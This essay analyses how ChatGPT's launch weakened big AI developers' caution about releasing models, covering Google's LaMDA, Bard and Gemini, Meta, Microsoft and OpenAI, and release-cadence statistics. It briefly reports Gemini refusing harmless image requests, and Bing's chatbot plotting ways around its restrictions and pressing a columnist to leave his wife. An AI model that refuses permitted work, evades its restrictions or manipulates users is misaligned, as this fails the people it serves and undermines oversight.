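# How ChatGPT changed big technology companies' caution about releasing AI, and what that means for AI timelines

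## Background: Google's unreleased chatbots and the argument from caution

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. By then Google had been building chatbots for years but had kept them almost entirely to itself. This was an example of deployment caution, a developer's choice to hold back a working system because of possible harm, embarrassment or legal exposure. Some people who forecast AI progress took such caution as a reason to expect powerful AI to reach the world slowly. That reason began to look weaker when Google, after reportedly declaring a "code red", or internal emergency, over ChatGPT, released its own chatbot, Bard, within four months of ChatGPT's launch. It is still unclear how much weaker, partly because some developers began holding models back again in 2026.

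### Language models and chatbots

A language model is a program that computes which word is likely to come next in a piece of text. Engineers make one by running huge amounts of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and changing those numbers until the predictions improve. This first and usually largest stage of training is called pretraining. The model can then write by predicting one word after another, and if the text so far is a conversation, it writes a reply. A chatbot is any program that converses with people, and many older ones relied on hand-written rules instead. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017. *LaMDA*, a 2021 Google post, explains that the network works out how the words in a passage relate to one another and then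 predicts what comes next. Google made the design freely available, so OpenAI could build on it too.

### Meena and LaMDA

On 28 January 2020, Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that Google had trained on public social-media conversations. Paid raters held about 100 conversations with Meena and marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the person had just written. The second mark was needed because vague replies can easily pass as sensible. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, built a dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok"; raters judged 70% of its replies sensible and none specific. On the average of the two marks, Meena scored 79% and people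 scored 86%. Mitsuku, which had won the main chatbot prize four years running, scored 56%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*.

Neither mark measured safety. Google told the raters to use common sense and to fail a reply that seemed factually wrong, but an abusive reply that made sense and fit the conversation could still score full points. Adiwardana and Luong left factual accuracy, as a separate quality, for later work. They cited safety and bias as the reason for not offering a public demonstration, but said they might share the model itself with researchers within months.

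The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that Meena's developers had wanted at least a limited release, like that of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2, which went to researchers first. Google's leadership refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the Journal that leadership cited the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. The full article is available from Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

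The team enlarged the system and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Google showed it at its developer conference on 18 May 2021 (Tech Brew, *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto*, 2021). The audience saw two recorded conversations. LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto in one and a paper airplane in the other.

The technical paper, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), followed in January 2022. It described a model of up to 137 billion parameters, about fifty times Meena's size, and reported that size alone did little for safety. Further training on examples labelled by human raters did help, together with access to outside tools such as a search system. Even then, only 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world had a known source. When the researchers had LaMDA play Mount Everest as a teaching exercise, about 30% of its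 replies contained facts they could not trace to a source. These measurements by Google's own staff showed that the faults the company cited were real. The researchers called the system a recipe for eventual products and wrote that it was not the final version.

Two of LaMDA's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, kept pressing for wider access anyway. They asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, tried to get it into Google Assistant (the voice helper on phones and speakers), and later asked for a public demonstration. The Assistant team did run experiments with LaMDA, the Journal's sources said, but executives would not allow a public demo. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the two to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character. According to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer at the time, the company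 considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but dropped the plan because of the controversy he had started internally. Google fired Lemoine after he published his conversations with LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient, so he is not a neutral witness, and the article gives no other source for his account of the plan.

Members of the public first got to try LaMDA on 25 August 2022, through an app called AI Test Kitchen. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported that the app would go at first to small groups of users in the United States, who had to apply. 9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts* lists three demonstrations: describing an imagined place, breaking a goal into smaller tasks, and chatting about dogs. ChatGPT, which would answer questions on almost anything,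 came out three months later.

### Competing explanations for the delay

Google's executives have given several reasons for the delay, not all of them caution. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, told a staff meeting in December 2022 that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small startup, according to a CNBC account reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Current and former employees described similar concerns to the Journal and traced them to episodes including a public fight over the departure of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Some staff also had in mind Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler. Executives also feared for the search-advertising business, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue of Google's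 parent company, Alphabet. A Google spokesman explained the delay more simply, saying that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day.

Google's reasons came up again in the US government's antitrust case over the company's dominance of search. Prabhakar Raghavan, then in charge of search, testified that releasing the technology had not yet seemed responsible because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity" (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). The Justice Department argued that Google had held the technology back to protect its search monopoly, and pointed to how fast the company moved once Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, entered the race.

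Both sides stood to gain from their explanations of the delay. Proof that Google had deliberately delayed progress would have helped the government show harm to consumers, while Google would look better if it had delayed for ethical reasons. Google did not invent its stated concern for the trial, since the Meena announcement had cited safety and bias nearly four years before the testimony. But the announcement doesn't show how much that concern influenced Google compared with advertising revenue.

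Deployment caution includes fear of harm and fear of embarrassment, but not unfinished engineering or the wish to protect search income from a better product. Caution, unfinished engineering and protecting search income all contributed to Google's delay in the 34 months between Meena's announcement and ChatGPT, but outsiders can only estimate how much each contributed.

### The argument from caution

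The forecasting argument can be set out like this:

1. New AI methods have taken years to reach the public.
2. Part of that delay was deliberate caution on the part of developers.
3. Caution will persist, or grow as models become more capable.
4. So transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, will arrive later than technical progress alone suggests.

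ChatGPT came out nearly five and a half years after the transformer paper, which supports premise 1 reasonably well for this one technology. People who expect slow change usually add that most technologies take decades to go from invention to wide effect. Critics reply that someone could have said the same about AI forty years ago, and that it doesn't show how many years the next case will take. Google's record supports premise 2, with the reservations above about motive, and so does OpenAI's initial refusal to publish GPT-2 in full.

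Premise 3 is the one that events after ChatGPT put in doubt. It is a forecast about how companies will behave, and it was reasonable in the autumn of 2022. Google had repeatedly turned down its own researchers and let two of them leave rather than promise a release. There was also a general reason to expect continued caution, since a more capable model can do more damage and a company that depends on public trust has more to lose. Yet Google released Bard to the public in March 2023, and told the Journal that, with so much excitement about the technology, it had wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

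The conclusion also depends on what "arrive" means. Transformative AI is defined above by its effects, so a delay in release can postpone it. But a forecaster who asks when some developer will first possess such a system can ignore release dates almost entirely. Caution is also only one reason to expect a long wait. Epoch AI, a research group, has published a case for long timelines with a median estimate of 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Its main reasons are that trends in AI's economic impact point to about a decade at the earliest and that those trends will probably slow. Someone who holds that view can give up premise 3 without changing their forecast much.

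### Five stages from idea to wide use

"Delay" covers several different waits, and a developer's caution bears on some of them far more than on others.

| Stage | Google's chatbots | Can the developer's caution lengthen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea to working model | Transformer paper, June 2017; Meena announced, January 2020 | Slightly; research difficulty and computing cost dominate |
| Working model to internal deployment | Experiments with LaMDA for Assistant | Yes, if the company requires checks before its own staff use a model |
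| Internal deployment to restricted release | AI Test Kitchen, August 2022 | Yes, heavily |
| Restricted release to general release | Bard, March 2023 | Yes, heavily |
| General release to wide use | From 2023 | Slightly; customers, their habits and the law set most of the pace |

Restricted release normally means that only selected outside organisations get access. AI Test Kitchen admitted selected individuals instead, but it still counts as a restricted release. General release means that any paying customer or member of the public can get access.

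Release lag is the time between a developer having a working model and the public being able to use it. It spans the three middle stages, and its length depends on the starting date used. Counting from the May 2021 announcement, LaMDA took 15 months to reach AI Test Kitchen and about 22 months to reach the public through Bard, which was partly based on it. But De Freitas and Shazeer were already looking for ways to put LaMDA into Assistant in 2020, so counting from a working model gives more than two years. Published lags tend to be too short because the day a model first worked is usually harder to date than its announcement.

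Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Google was doing some of this by December 2022, when Dean told staff that its language models had so far been used "under the covers". Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count a system as internally deployed when it is available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that outsiders can also use but that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data. The narrower definition is more useful for measuring delay, which ends once the public has the model, but the broader one is better for judging what a company's models are doing inside it.

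The internal-public gap is how much more capable a developer's best internal model is than the best model the public can use. One can measure it in months of progress or in points on a capability test, and one measure can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a company always releases its best model six months after finishing it. The public is 5 points behind if the company's models improve by 10 points a year, and 10 points behind if they improve by 20. If progress speeds up enough, the public can fall further behind in capability even when the company releases its models sooner than it used to.

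The table also assumes that a model has to pass through every stage before it can matter much. Stix and colleagues argue that this may stop being true. They expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and they think it likely that a growing number will never be released, because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its owner as a private tool than as a product. In that case, caution about release could delay what the public sees while hardly slowing AI progress. As an early sign, Charnock and colleagues cite a disclosure by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, that its staff had used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of the model's own development.

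### Three separate questions

To tell whether the release lag shortened after ChatGPT, we need to compare the dates when companies finished their models with the dates when they released them, and the answer could differ by company. The frequency of releases doesn't measure the lag, since a developer can release a new model every month and still hold each one back for a year.

It is harder to tell whether any change is permanent. If Google released Bard because of pressure from a competitor, the shorter lag before release should last as long as the competition does, unless new models bring dangers serious enough to outweigh that pressure. A few years of fast releases are consistent with either a permanent or a temporary change.

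Even if the lag is permanently shorter, AI timelines may not change much. Removing a delay directly brings a date forward by at most the length of the delay. The indirect effects have no such limit. Early release brings in revenue and attracts competitors, and both may change how fast developers build the next model.

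## Comparing firms: why a rival's release changed the decision

For years, Google turned down its own researchers' requests to release a chatbot to the public, but it released Bard within four months of ChatGPT. Its language models probably did not become much safer in that time, but Google had more to lose by waiting. A simple rule shows how that change alone could reverse the decision.

### A rule for releasing or withholding

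A firm with a working model releases it when

G + L > H

G is the gain from release, such as new customers and revenue. L is the loss the firm avoids by not waiting. H is the expected harm to the firm: the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the resulting damage from lawsuits, lost trust or lost business. H includes harm to other people only to the extent that it also hurts the firm. L is close to zero while no rival has a comparable product, because impatient customers have nowhere else to go.

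The numbers below are illustrative and the units are arbitrary.

| Situation | G | L | H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival has released | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 < 5, withhold |
| A rival releases | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 > 5, release |
| Expected harm then rises | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 < 8, withhold |

The firm releases the product in the second row only because it would now lose 4 by waiting. The product is no safer or more profitable than in the first row. For pressure from rivals to change the decision, L has to exceed H minus G, which is 3 when the expected harm is 5 and 6 when it is 8. So if models become more dangerous to release, it will take more competition for firms to release them.

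A rival's launch can also lower H. Once millions of people have seen one chatbot make things up, the next one's errors are less of a scandal. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat in 2023 that faults which had surprised the public a year earlier would hardly be news any more. Suppose the rival's release raises L only to 2 but also cuts H from 5 to 3. The firm still releases, because its gain of 2 plus L comes to 4, which is more than 3. The public should stay tolerant even if the rival goes away, but in this example the firm would then hold back, because the gain of 2 alone is less than 3.

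### Why a search company had more to lose

Google held about 93% of the search market in May 2023, according to Tech.co's *Microsoft Scraps Waitlist for Bing's AI Chat, Adds Multiple Features*. That share affects every term in the rule. Google's G was smaller than a newcomer's, because some people who asked a chatbot a question would otherwise have run a search and seen advertisements. Its H was larger because, as Jeff Dean had told staff, Google had more of a reputation to lose. Microsoft's Bing had a small share, so a chatbot that replaced ordinary Bing searches cost Microsoft little revenue, and each user it drew away from Google was a gain.

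Google's position changed most in L, what it stood to lose by waiting. Before ChatGPT, Google lost almost nothing by waiting. Afterwards, waiting put its search business at risk. Google had been slow to release AI because it had that business to protect, and it now hurried for the same reason. A forecaster who had watched the company only before November 2022 could easily have concluded that it was cautious by nature, when its caution depended on its circumstances.

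Only H corresponds to deployment caution; the wish to protect search advertising shows up in the rule as a low G.

### What would make the change last, and what would undo it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled a related problem nine years before ChatGPT. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. When all capabilities are known, the leading team's safety settles at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety so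 far that winning wouldn't be worth the risk. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.2. Extra teams make a disaster more likely in most versions of the model. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The model covers building AI rather than releasing it, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so it applies to chatbot launches only by analogy.

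The release rule has a similar implication for leads. The shorter wait is permanent only if G + L stays above H. That would happen if several developers stayed close enough together that a pause always lost customers, and if the penalties for a bad launch stayed low.

A large lead could reverse this change. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and evaluating them, largely because of competition. But if a company's AI systems began speeding up its own research, and it was confident of being solidly ahead, it would feel less pressure to release. The gap between its internal and public models would then grow. This is a well-connected outsider's judgement, not a measurement, but it follows directly from the rule, because L falls back towards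 zero. A company that keeps its best model for internal research delays the public's access to it but does not necessarily use it more carefully, whereas in the 2013 model a bigger lead makes the leader safer.

Costly incidents would raise H, the expected harm. One firm's lawsuit or lost contracts can raise it for every firm with a similar product, so one bad enough failure might slow the whole industry.

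Binding rules could raise H by fining firms that release unsafe models, and lower L if they also hold back rivals. In the illustrative case, a rule that cut L from 4 to 1 would make the firm withhold even if its own expected harm stayed at 5. Governments can also delay a release without a law. The Information reported in June 2026 that OpenAI would first give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to.

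### Galactica and Bing

Nobody outside the firm observes H, so one can fit the rule to almost any past decision. The rule is more useful for making predictions. An embarrassing launch should slow a firm's later launches only if the harm from the embarrassment was large compared with the pressure from rivals.

Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientists whose training data included 48 million scientific papers. No rival's chatbot had forced the launch, which Pineau described as a low-key release of a research project. But one critic at the time, quoted in Hasnain (2022), thought that big technology companies kept launching such things because they felt that "otherwise someone else might". If the critic was right, these companies already feared being overtaken before ChatGPT made that fear urgent.

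Galactica produced scientific text that sounded plausible but was often false, and some of it was offensive. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reported that the team paused the public demonstration on 17 November 2022, three days after announcing the model, but kept the models available to researchers who asked. Pineau said that Meta had misjudged people's expectations, because users treated a research project as a product that would write their papers for them. In the rule's terms, Meta had set H too low.

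The episode made Meta more careful about access for a while. Meta released its next language model, Llama, on 24 February 2023, only about three months after the failed demonstration, but researchers had to fill in a form to get it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, said this was because of the reaction to Galactica. A week after the release, someone leaked the model's parameters online. The restriction lasted about five months, until Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July. Meanwhile, ChatGPT, which also made things up, had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. Its success probably changed Meta's view of what it could gain or lose more than Galactica had changed its view of the risk.

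Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot as a limited preview in February 2023. As the challenger in search, it was responding more to an opportunity than to a threat. OpenAI, whose technology Microsoft was using, had reportedly warned it against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, but Microsoft went ahead. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* both rely on a single Wall Street Journal report, so they don't confirm each other.

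The chatbot argued with early users, plotted ways around its restrictions, and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* traced the trouble to conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or let users provoke it. The company then limited users to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. These limits took little away from most users. According to *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the vast majority found their answers within 5 exchanges, and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more.

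Microsoft soon began loosening its chat limits. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that the company first raised them to 6 exchanges per conversation and 60 a day, and Digital Trends reported limits of 10 and 120 by 8 March. KTVZ's *Microsoft opens up its AI-powered Bing to all users* reported that in May, less than three months after the preview began, Microsoft opened the chatbot to anyone who signed in through its Edge browser. Microsoft said customers had held more than half a billion chats by then.

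The failure led to an easy fix that lowered H and kept most of G, and it didn't slow the wider release. It also shows that the rule is too crude in treating the choice as release or withhold. Firms can often release a limited version and relax the limits later, so a moderate rise in expected harm may only change what they release.

### Google's failures in 2024

In early February 2024, Google let users of Gemini, its chatbot formerly called Bard, create pictures of people. ChatGPT could already make pictures, so Google was catching up again, although it mentioned no rival when explaining the launch. Within weeks, users were posting images of Black American Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Gemini also often refused requests to draw white people.

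Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed the failure on two errors. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, but failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. So the failure came partly from Google's attempt to avoid the embarrassments of earlier image generators. A company can design a product to behave very cautiously and still release it before checking how that caution works.

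Google paused Gemini's images of people and promised extensive testing before restoring them. In a memo, Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). The memo mentioned a relaunch within weeks, but the relaunch took about six months. In late August, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that paying users would get the feature first. Free users still couldn't generate images of people in October, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024).

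The embarrassment made Google wait a long time again with this feature, but not with all its AI products. On 14 May 2024, less than three months after the pause, Google began showing American users AI Overviews, which are summaries written by its Gemini models within search results. Bing had offered AI-written answers for about 15 months by then.

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that in the following days one summary recommended eating a rock a day and another listed glue as a pizza ingredient. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, there was little serious writing about eating rocks, so the system relied on satire republished by a geological software provider. The glue came from a sarcastic forum post, and in a few other cases the system misread a web page. Google kept the feature but narrowed it. It added a way to detect nonsensical questions, relied less on posts by ordinary users and restricted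 when summaries would appear, according to Value The Markets' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*.

AI Overviews is the most telling of Google's cases because it put the risk inside Search, the product whose reputation the company had most reason to protect. If public ridicule were enough to restore the caution of 2020 to 2022, it should have done so here. But *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Google put its new Gemini 3 model into Search on the day of its release in November 2025, which Google called its fastest such deployment ever. That was 18 months after AI Overviews was ridiculed for its answers about rocks and glue, so Google may have slowed down for a while in between, but the slowdown did not last.

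### OpenAI's own code red

Gemini 3 put OpenAI in something like the position Google had been in three years earlier. ChatGPT was still ahead, with over 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website had fallen from at least 6 billion in October 2025 to 5.84 billion in November. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red", which people familiar with the matter confirmed to Bloomberg. Its *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that OpenAI would delay work on advertising and autonomous agents while it improved ChatGPT.

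OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and a new image generator on 16 December. The evidence is mixed on whether a rival's launch brought the GPT-5.2 release forward. Altman's memo had already promised a new reasoning model for the following week, so the model must have been nearly ready. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that GPT-5.2 had taken many months and that the code red had helped the release but had not determined its date (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's executives also told reporters that the model was not a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), though they had an obvious interest in not seeming rushed. However, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* mentions reports that some employees wanted more time to improve the model. If those reports are right, competition may have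 brought the release forward, but probably by weeks rather than months.

OpenAI called the code red because it was losing ground commercially to Google, and it responded by moving staff and computing power to ChatGPT. Work on advertising and agents slowed because they got less attention, not because OpenAI feared what they might do. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*, reported that the alert would run for eight weeks and end with another big product update. They also reported that OpenAI had called earlier code reds over the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude models. Altman has described his policy as "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen". The earlier code reds matter more than the date of GPT-5.2 for judging whether ChatGPT's effect on L is permanent. The effect of a single shock might have faded as companies adjusted,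 but the pressure returned each time a competitor drew close, even for OpenAI, which had started the race.

### Serving cost, business model and product quality

Besides competition, another possible reason for the change is the cost of computing. A chatbot needs computing power for every reply, and a company with Google's number of users would have had a large bill. That would lower G, which can explain part of Google's long wait and fits the small scale of AI Test Kitchen. But it doesn't explain why the wait ended when it did, because the cost of a reply is unlikely to have collapsed between ChatGPT's launch and Bard's. A shortage of computing power hasn't stopped other launches either. Kahn and colleagues note that in December 2024 OpenAI was announcing new products almost daily while complaining that it could hardly find enough computing power to meet demand.

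The lack of a business model has a similar weakness as an explanation. Google had no proven way to earn as much from a conversation as from a search in 2022, and it still had none when it released Bard in March 2023. During its code red, three years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI postponed advertising to concentrate on keeping its users, even though it was still trying to break even by 2030. Once a rival is taking their customers, firms seem willing to release a product before they know how it will make money.

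Product quality is harder to rule out as an explanation. Pichai said in a 2025 interview that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway, and that the product "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT appeared. If so, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by months, not years. But Pichai also said that the chatbot had not reached a level at which people would have been "okay with Google putting out that product". That standard is specific to Google, and it mixes unfinished engineering with fear for the company's reputation. Google's 2024 launches also had obvious faults, so Google had either loosened its 2022 standard or missed the faults.

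By the time of Gemini 3 the models were better, which lowers H even if a company's attitude to risk stays the same. Google's confidence in late 2025 may therefore have come as much from having fewer failures to be embarrassed about as from having a close competitor. Separating the two effects would require more than launch dates. We would also need to know how often each model failed in testing before release, and what failure rate the company was prepared to accept.

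## Counting releases: Google's Gemini models and the industry's pace

The number of models an AI company releases mostly reflects how fast it finishes new ones, and shows little about how long each finished model waits before the public can use it. Counting releases is still the easiest way to argue that AI companies have become less cautious, because release dates are public. Google looks like a striking case because it refused for years to release a chatbot, then released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks in the autumn of 2026.

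### Google's releases since Bard

The table gives the date when the public could first use each of Google's main language models. It includes models that Google labelled "preview" or "experimental", because a model that anyone can use has been generally released. Most dates from 2024 onwards come from Google's release notes for the Gemini API, which developers use to build Gemini into their own software. The flagships are PaLM 2, the Pro models, and then Argon and Carbon. Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper than the flagships.

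| Model | First public access | Days since previous model | Days since previous flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, running on LaMDA | 21 March 2023 | – | – |
| PaLM 2 | 10 May 2023 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 6 December 2023 | 210 | 210 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 April 2024 | 125 | 125 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | 31 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 215 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | 56 | 302 |
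| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 April 2025 | 23 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 215 | 238 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 29 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 64 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 89 | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 63 | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 23 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 20 | – |
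| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 41 | 236 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | 2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 6 | – |

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Argon as "rolling out soon" in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, and opened it to everyone in a second post on 13 October. Google's posts *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* give the November dates, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* match them.

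Excluding Bard, which ran on an existing model, Google released two of these models in 2023, three in 2024, five in 2025 and nine in 2026 up to 18 November. Two were flagships in 2023, one in 2024, and three in both 2025 and 2026, so the whole increase from 2025 to 2026 came from models below the top tier.

The intervals between releases are harder to interpret. The median gap between all models was 56 days up to the end of 2025 and 28 days in 2026. The median gap between flagships fell from 210 days to 93, but that compares five gaps with three, and one of the three is the 28 days from Argon to Carbon. If we split the same eight gaps into an earlier and a later half, the median barely changes, from about 168 days to about 165. Eight gaps are too few to show whether Google's flagship releases sped up.

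The result also depends on the choice of dates. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 but didn't add it to the API until April. Using the announcement dates for 1.5 Pro and Argon makes the pace of releases slightly slower in the later half than in the earlier one.

Gemini 3.5 Pro is missing from the table because Google never released it and reportedly shelved it. That left 236 days between the flagship models 3.1 Pro and Argon, during which Google released four Flash models. Someone counting models would have concluded that Google was speeding up, even though it released no new flagship in that time. The gap also showed in test results. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, listed six developers with a model scoring above 50 on its intelligence index, not including Google, which had released 3.5 Flash two months earlier.

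We can't tell from release dates whether Google shelved 3.5 Pro out of caution or because the model was disappointing. The release would be missing from the table in either case, but only the first reason would count as deployment caution.

"Flagship" is also a loose category. Google called 3.5 Flash its most intelligent model for sustained work on coding and agent tasks in its release notes, so it could count as a flagship, which would split the 236 days into 89 and 147. A month after Argon's general release, the cheaper Hydrogen scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index against Argon's 50, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen, A Faster AI Model For Everyone* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reported that Neon was already replacing Argon 36 days after Argon's general release.

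### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

On 20 April 2023, a month after Bard opened, Pichai announced that Google would merge its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Researchers at Google Brain had worked on the transformer and on Meena. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, was best known for AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis took charge of the combined group, Google DeepMind, which later built Gemini.

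Merging Brain and DeepMind could have sped up Google's models. Each had been training its own large language models, which split the researchers and computing power between them. A single team could put everything into one model and finish it sooner. Gemini 1.0 reached the public 230 days after Google announced the merger.

But the merger can't explain PaLM 2, which came out only 20 days later. The merger's effect on later models is hard to separate from that of competition, since the pressure that made Google hurry Bard out was also a good reason to merge the groups. If the merger did help, it helped Google turn ideas into working models faster, which a company could do without becoming any less cautious about releasing them.

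### Industry counts

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted flagship releases from seven developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. He found 8 in 2023 (starting in March), 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days to 29, then 14, then 8.

A gap like this depends heavily on the number of developers. If seven developers release equally often and a new model appears every 8 days, each releases one about every 56 days. If two developers each release a model every 60 days, evenly spaced, a new one appears every 30 days. If three more join at the same pace, the gap falls to 12 days, even though no developer is releasing more often. Something like this has been happening. According to Artificial Analysis, one or two developers at a time held the lead for most of the period since late 2022, but four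 more had come within ten points of it by July 2026.

Stricter counts show less acceleration. *Plotting AI model release cadence* tested a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that releases were speeding up at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. It counted only major releases from early 2023 to mid-2026 and found 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, 8 from Google (the table above lists 12 for the same period), 7 from Meta and 5 from DeepSeek. Releases were accelerating at two of the five companies. Mollick suggested that AI might be helping Anthropic and OpenAI build AI, which again concerns how fast they produce models.

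At the other extreme, the newsletter *The Memo* (2026) counted one "major" model every 22 hours in April 2026. Segreto's average gap for the first half of the year was nearly nine times as long, and most of the difference must come from which models each one counted.

A single model can also have several releases. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a free experimental version on 25 March 2025, a paid preview on 4 April, updated previews on 6 May and 5 June, and a stable version on 17 June. Depending on how releases are counted, that is either one or five in 84 days. Version numbers are not a reliable way to count, because companies choose them for marketing as well as technical reasons and can change them within weeks, as when Gemini 3.8 Flash followed 3.7 Flash after 20 days.

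Counting only the releases that advanced the frontier would be more informative. Tunguz, a venture investor, found that the rate of releases from major developers did not trend upward between November 2025 and the summer of 2026. The best score on Artificial Analysis's index jumped by at least three points about every three and a half months.

Epoch AI takes a similar approach in a table that separates record-setting models from other releases. Among models that answer without reasoning at length first, five in a row set records between September 2024 and February 2025: two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Claude and GPT-4.5. The last four raised the record only from 132.7 to 137.6. The second version of 2.0 Flash beat the first by 0.6 points, much less than the uncertainty in either score, so even a count of records can include improvements too small to matter.

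### Why release cadence doesn't measure release lag

Suppose a developer finishes a new model on the first of every month and holds each one back for seven months.

| Model | Finished | Released | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 1 August | 7 months |
| B | 1 February | 1 September | 7 months |
| C | 1 March | 1 October | 7 months |
| D | 1 April | 1 November | 7 months |

At the end of July, the company has seven finished models that nobody outside it can use. From August it releases a new model every month, so it looks as if it releases everything as soon as it can. Another developer might finish only two models a year and release each after two weeks. It would look slow in a count of releases, but its customers would be using much newer models.

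The relationship between the two measures is simple:

time between releases = time between completions + change in the wait

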